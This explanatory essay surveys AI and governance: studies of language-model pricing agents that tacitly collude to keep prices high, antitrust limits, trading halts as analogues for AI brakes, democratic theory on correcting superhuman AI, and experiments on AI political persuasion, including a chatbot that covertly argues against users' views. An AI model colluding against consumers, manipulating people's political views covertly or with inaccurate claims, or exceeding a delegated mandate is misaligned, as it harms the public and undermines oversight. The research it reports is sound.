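Rivals can all earn more by keeping prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms each pay $1 for a product. If they compete, the price is about $1.33 and each earns 8 cents per potential customer. If they all charge $2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 20 cents. A firm that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 earns 34 cents. But if the cut starts a price war that returns everyone to 8 cents, the firm loses more in two rounds than it gained by undercutting. Human rivals have usually had to talk to reach an understanding that keeps prices high, whereas software can watch every price and respond at once.

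Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would collude on prices without being told to. In 42 runs of 300 rounds each, two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents couldn't communicate, yet prices ended up above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference, and one version brought profits close to a monopolist's.

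The researchers then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set higher prices, which suggests that such reasoning helped keep prices up. Fish and colleagues later found similar behaviour in GPT-5.2.

Real markets have more variety. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the number of sellers and how alike they were. They instructed "patient" agents to care about profits far into the future.

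| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that collusion mostly disappears with enough competitors, but Lee found that this depends on the model. In Lee's markets of four identical agents, Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 72 per cent and DeepSeek 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Lee used each company's cheapest model, so the figures may not apply to the companies' best models. Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices either. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price,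 while DeepSeek undercut it slightly and earned the most.

The way a company sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw every past price and chose a new one each round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their strategy every 25 rounds. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

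The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Hadfield and Koh cite a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins rose when two local competitors both adopted the software, but not when only one did. The researchers had to infer adoption from the stations' pricing patterns. The software predates today's language models, so the study shows that algorithms can raise real prices but not how much language models have raised them. Several airlines, including Delta, now use generative AI in pricing.

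### What antitrust law can reach

In the United States, companies that set the same high price break the law only if they agreed to do so. It is legal for each one to watch the others and decide not to undercut them. EU law also covers looser coordination but still requires some contact between the companies. The requirement of an agreement, which is also at issue in the lawsuit over slowing AI development, protects an honest shopkeeper who matches the price across the street. It would also protect two companies whose AI agents kept prices high the way Fish's did.

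The law can apply to companies that share a pricing service. In November 2025 the US Justice Department settled a civil case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The settlement bars the company from using detailed, real-time pricing data, according to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*. The department has also argued that competitors can break the law by jointly using a pricing algorithm, even if they don't always use it in the same way.

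In May, the department official Daniel Glad warned companies about criminal charges in a speech called *Old Crime, New Code*. He said that "The model did it" is no defence for a company that doesn't understand its own pricing technology. But Mondaq's article, also called *Old Crime, New Code*, explains that prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors had agreed. The law firm A&O Shearman adds in *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. In a 2015 case, people had agreed to fix the price of posters and used software to carry out the plan, and the case ended in a guilty plea.

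Legislators could drop the requirement of an agreement when software sets the price, but a court would then have to decide what the competitive price should have been. That is easy in a simulation but very hard in a real market, where high prices may reflect high costs. Limits on data sharing are more practical and have some support from Keppo and colleagues, who found that unequal access to data cut the price increase from 22 per cent to 7.

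Companies could also instruct their agents not to collude. This helped in Keppo's experiments, but Lee describes another study in which an instruction alone failed and outside enforcement worked. Regulators could test a company's whole pricing system, both the model and the setup, in a simulated market before the system goes live.

### The flash crash and trading halts

Stock exchanges already make machines wait for people. On 6 May 2010, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to American share prices, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. About $1 trillion of market value disappeared in some 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and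 Koh, who think automated trading probably made the crash worse.

At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices soon began to recover. A few companies' shares had traded for as little as one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The market-wide halts that regulators introduced after the 1987 crash didn't take effect that day because the fall was slightly too small. Regulators then lowered the threshold and added five-minute pauses for individual shares. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index now stops trading across the country for 15 minutes. These halts happened four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and gave traders time to read the news and find money.

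A similar brake on AI development would be much harder to build. An exchange can stop every trade in a share because all trading venues obey the same halt, whereas AI agents run on the computers of many companies in many countries. A fall in price is also a simple trigger that everyone can see, but there is no equally clear sign that an AI system is about to do harm.

Exchanges could also undo the worst of the damage in 2010 by cancelling trades, but nobody can reverse the theft of secret data or the release of a model's code onto the internet.

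A pause helps only if it gives people enough time to understand what is happening. Traders in 2020 needed 15 minutes. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and nearly five years passed before prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to it through fake orders. A 15-minute pause would achieve little if an AI system did something its overseers couldn't follow.

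Badly designed trading halts can cause the panic they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell by 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, the markets closed early twice in four days, and the government suspended the rule.

Halts are more promising for AI agents that handle money. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023, about a quarter of its deposits, and most of them had to read the news and decide for themselves. Agents managing people's savings could do the same in minutes, especially if many were copies of one model and reacted alike. Banks could delay large withdrawals by agents until the account holder confirms them, but they would need to know which withdrawals agents are making. Hadfield and Koh suggest that every agent that makes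 contracts or payments be registered to a person or company that answers for it. A regulator could then stop all copies of a faulty agent at once, as an exchange halts trading in a single company's shares.

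## What democracy assumes about human minds

A regulator who can halt every copy of a faulty AI agent has great power. In a democracy, that regulator answers, through a legislature, to voters who know much less about AI. This works as long as voters can follow the main arguments, judge roughly how things have turned out, and remove officials who do badly.

### Four arguments for self-government

Suppose an AI system divides up a country's health budget and saves 5,000 more lives a year than the officials it replaced. Four political philosophers offer different reasons to hesitate before giving it the job permanently.

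John Rawls held that people who use political power must be able to justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens can follow. Officials who close a town's maternity ward, for example, owe residents an explanation they can weigh, even if they still disagree. The officials can't give such an explanation if the only true one is a calculation that nobody can follow.

Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone who could interfere in your life at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. On this view, people under the health system would be unfree, however well it treated them, unless they could contest and change its decisions.

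David Estlund points out that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A dietician may know what you should eat but can't order you to eat it. The 5,000 lives are an excellent reason for a parliament to take the system's advice, but they don't give the system any authority of its own.

Hélène Landemore argues that democracy also produces good decisions, because many people who think differently can outperform a few experts, partly because their mistakes offset one another. If three people guess that a bridge will cost $70 million, $110 million and $135 million, and it costs $100 million, their average of $105 million is closer than any single guess.

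Estlund's argument holds however capable AI becomes. Landemore's is more vulnerable to advances in AI, since a system that guesses $101 million beats the whole group. People could still improve on its answers wherever their mistakes differ from its own, but that justifies only consulting them, not giving each of them a vote. Rawls and Pettit ask for the same things whoever governs, but people may become unable to do their part.

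### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government share an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests this assumption by imagining an AI authority far more capable than any human institution. A constitution puts the AI in charge of one limited field, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. The AI at least tries to do its job. People may suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically.

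| Test | What it asks | Human comparison | Result for the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A secret formula used in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself, and penalise it? | Central banks | Weakens, though technical progress may help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, though technical progress may help |
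| Non-domination | Can people contest and control it? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' right to object to EU bills | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

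In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing, although the program's maker kept secret the formula it uses to predict whether offenders will commit more crimes. Publishing the formula would solve that problem. But if people could read an AI system's complete reasoning and still couldn't follow it, no disclosure rule would help. Non-domination fails for a similar reason. A legislature can rewrite the mandate of an overbearing agency, but that wouldn't narrow the gap in ability between people and an AI system.

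Rost also expects safeguards that now work separately to fail together. If a central bank is secretive, parliament can still replace its governor. But following the AI authority's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require the same ability, so people who lack it lose all three safeguards at once.

An obvious objection is that Rost applies tests from democratic theory to an AI defined as beyond human understanding, which was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the tests. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't show that such an AI could ever have passed the first test.

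Rost may also overstate how much people would fail to understand. Rost argues that a superintelligent system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. But an answer that is hard to find can still be easy to explain. The health system might find that moving two ambulances would save forty lives a year, and anyone could see why from a map. Decisions based on a thirty-year forecast would be much harder to justify this way.

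### AI that governs and AI that people govern

Nobody has given an AI system the authority Rost describes. In 2026 the more pressing question is whether people can govern the companies that build AI and the agents they run, and only part of the analysis applies to that question.

Rawls's demand becomes much easier to meet, because the regulator has to justify its own decisions, not the model's. Citizens can understand why a rule requires an outsider to test a new model before anyone uses it, even if they know nothing about how the model works. The demand for accountability changes little, because a regulator still has to judge whether the company has complied. Rost expects safeguards to fail together wherever AI's abilities grow faster than the tools for understanding it.

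The two cases can also merge. If officials accept nearly all of a program's recommendations, as the clerks in Polish job centres did, the program effectively makes the decisions, even if the officials hold the legal authority.

Central banks and constitutional courts fit the assumption better than they might seem to, because voters can judge them without checking their technical work. Few voters could check a bank's economic model or a judgment on the separation of powers, and most of the people who produce them are unelected. But the Bank of England has to aim for 2 per cent inflation, and its governor must write a public letter to the finance minister if inflation misses that target by more than a percentage point. Anyone who buys groceries can see roughly how the Bank is doing. In many countries, judges who disagree with a ruling publish their reasons, so citizens learn that experts are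 divided and why. The people can also overrule a court, though it may take a long time. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and a constitutional amendment allowed one in 1913.

Democracies have therefore tolerated rulers who know more than voters when the results are visible, rival experts can criticise the rulers, and somebody can replace them. An AI authority could have visible results, but its rival experts would mostly have to be other AI systems, which may share its blind spots.

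### Whether AI can out-argue voters

Democratic debate also assumes that no side is so persuasive that its audience cannot resist. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with one of 19 language models that argued for it. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

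Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the models became less accurate as they offered more facts. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so rules that cover only the largest developers wouldn't reach every campaign.

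In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, whom they paid to prepare and allowed to choose the issues. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

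The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage was mostly what Vinge called weak superhumanity, which comes from running faster.

All these people had agreed to a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily life. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used the normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

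The single conversation would have changed the votes of about 21 per cent of people in a referendum on a $1,500 monthly income. Eight weeks of hints would have changed about 1 per cent, which could be due to chance. The chatbot rarely had a chance to drop a hint. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page, 40 per cent of participants never saw basic income mentioned.

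This is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly steer an election through small talk, although an eight-week study of one policy can't rule out slower effects. It is less reassuring about people who ask for political advice. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a public opinion research centre, in which 10 per cent of American adults said they had used AI to decide whom to vote for or planned to. If all of them had a conversation as persuasive as the one on basic income, and every conversation pushed the same way, the total vote would move by at most 2 percentage points.

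The real effect would probably be smaller, because people hold firmer views on candidates than on an unfamiliar policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. A shift that size could still matter in a close election, but outsiders could catch a chatbot that openly took sides by asking it about the candidates.

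### Whether AI can help people deliberate

AI can also help people argue with one another. In 2024 Google DeepMind published the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that laws were legitimate if they came from discussion among free and equal citizens. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the machine works. Members of a small group each write down their opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The machine then holds a simulated election. Members criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it.

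In a hypothetical example, five people discuss whether to let 16-year-olds vote. The candidate statements are to lower the voting age, to try the change first in local elections, or to leave the age as it is.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it | Try it locally | Leave it alone |
| Two | Leave it alone | Try it locally | Lower it |
| One | Try it locally | Lower it | Leave it alone |

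Trying it locally beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one member put it first.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the AI mediator on 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. According to the summary *Habermas Machine*, human mediators increased agreement about as much, so the machine's main advantage is that it takes seconds and could serve far more groups.

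Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't want discussion steered towards consensus. In the voting-age example, the group statement would hide that four of the five wanted something else. A parliament might need that information more than the compromise.

A later experiment avoids this problem because the AI writes no statement. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a disputed policy. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote down their thoughts alone or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups had better discussions, and a typical one scored higher than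 about 62 per cent of the video groups. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. However, an AI model scored the discussions, and the researchers checked only 108 messages by hand.

### What the public wanted and what Congress did

In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Labow reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

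The poll ran from 24 to 28 September. Two weeks earlier, some House Democrats had asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by 28 September the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before November's elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Members of Congress disagreed about what to do, and President Trump opposed regulation.

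This gap shows that a large majority can hold a view without getting a federal law. It doesn't show that AI moved too fast for Congress or was too complicated for it. In 2013, when guns were changing little, around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks fell six votes short in the Senate.

The poll also asked people about speed without mentioning the downsides of slowing down. About half considered promoting innovation highly important. California, New York and Illinois did respond with laws. In June, a bipartisan House proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

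A more serious problem for democratic control is that voters didn't know which party to choose. In the same poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. People who want AI to slow down can't easily vote for that unless a party offers it.

### Elections on a fixed calendar

Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years. If AI's task horizon doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it becomes 64 times as long between elections. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it becomes about 11 times as long. Either way, candidates campaign on AI policy without knowing what AI will be able to do during most of their term.

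Some countries can hold elections sooner. In 2024 the British prime minister called one on 22 May, and the country voted six weeks later. But a government can also time an early election to its own advantage. A fixed date prevents this and stops a government from delaying an election it expects to lose.

Legislators can act between elections, as Congress did in two weeks in 2008, but fixed election dates slow them down as a vote approaches. On 16 September, seven weeks before the vote, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the time for action before the elections as "essentially shut". Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' gains could still bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the differences between state laws.

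Governments often fill the gap with emergency powers, as the Commerce Department did in June. The Roman Republic set stricter limits on such powers, and Rost uses its system as a model of power that people can take back. A dictator served at most six months and could not change the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after 16 days. The system depended on other Romans being able to punish a dictator who stayed on. Modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies.

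### AI advisers for citizens and representatives

Another proposal is to give voters and legislators AI of their own. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* describes a tireless delegate for every citizen. It would watch the city council and the school board, track what representatives do between elections, file comments on proposed rules and suggest how to vote. Legislators could have AI advisers too. New Hampshire pays its 400 state representatives $100 a year and gives them almost no staff, so an assistant that could read a 300-page bill overnight would help them more than it would help a US senator.

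The same essay reports that today's systems do this badly. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but not much of the established press. Small changes in wording could reverse an agent's advice on shareholder votes. Agents given dull, repetitive work drifted from their original values. When the essay's author asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing.

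Ownership may be harder to fix than any of these. The company that runs a delegate can change it overnight, even though a citizen might want to use it to complain about that company. Pettit would call this domination even if the company never interfered. The essay proposes a duty of loyalty to the user, like a trustee's, with technical means of detecting violations.

AI delegates could also reduce the variety that Landemore values. If 100 million voters take advice from three models, a flaw in one model could mislead tens of millions of them in the same direction. Delegates would also make comments on proposed rules easy to produce and hard to interpret. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. If AI delegates wrote the comments, officials might learn little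 about how many people cared, even if the comments were genuine.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate for people, because most people don't have enough time to read and reply. Many more people could then take part, but they might not change their own minds, which is much of the purpose of deliberation.

### Citizens' assemblies and standing expertise

A citizens' assembly chooses people by lot, gives them experts to question and asks for recommendations. It suits AI policy fairly well, because members have time to learn and no donors to please. But assemblies can be slow. Ireland's began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum that followed took place eighteen months later.

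Meeting online saves time and money. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that more than 30,000 people had used by 2025. Software manages the queue of speakers and privately prompts quiet members to talk. In a Finnish trial, people's opinions shifted about as much on the platform as with a human moderator, online or in person. The platform's designers admit that they haven't been able to reproduce the friendships people form over coffee.

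A permanent citizens' assembly could respond faster still, and the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a standing citizens' council since 2019. The main objections are that whoever picks the question and the experts can influence the answer, and that voters can't remove members chosen by lot. Both are good reasons to leave the final decision to a parliament or a referendum.

Parliaments also need lasting expertise of their own. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, then closed it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Two current proposals would rebuild some of that expertise, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego wants a Senate committee on AI that could summon executives and demand their records. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House plan, would create an Office of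 AI Security in the Commerce Department. That office would answer to the president, so Congress would need the Senate committee to check what the office told it.

### Limits on delegating public decisions

The remaining reform is to keep some decisions away from AI altogether. Wisconsin's court allowed COMPAS to inform a sentence but not to determine it.

Rost describes three ways in which an AI system's limited role can grow. Legislators may keep handing over new tasks because the system did the last one well. In a crisis, the system may exceed its mandate, and people may excuse this because it succeeded. Or the boundary of its role may be vague, as it would be if a system that manages hospitals found that bad housing was making people ill. A constitution could slow the handover of tasks by requiring a special majority for each new one. Plans agreed in advance would help in a crisis, and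 a court could settle disputes about the boundary.

An expiry date for each delegation would help only if officials could still do the work without the AI system. Governments could test this by having staff run a benefits office or a tax appeals service by hand for a week each year. The work would be slower that week and some decisions would be worse. But if the staff couldn't manage at all, the legislature couldn't in practice use its right to switch the system off, and it would be better to learn that during a drill. Legislators may also be reluctant to pay to keep staff trained for this work when they seldom seem to need them.
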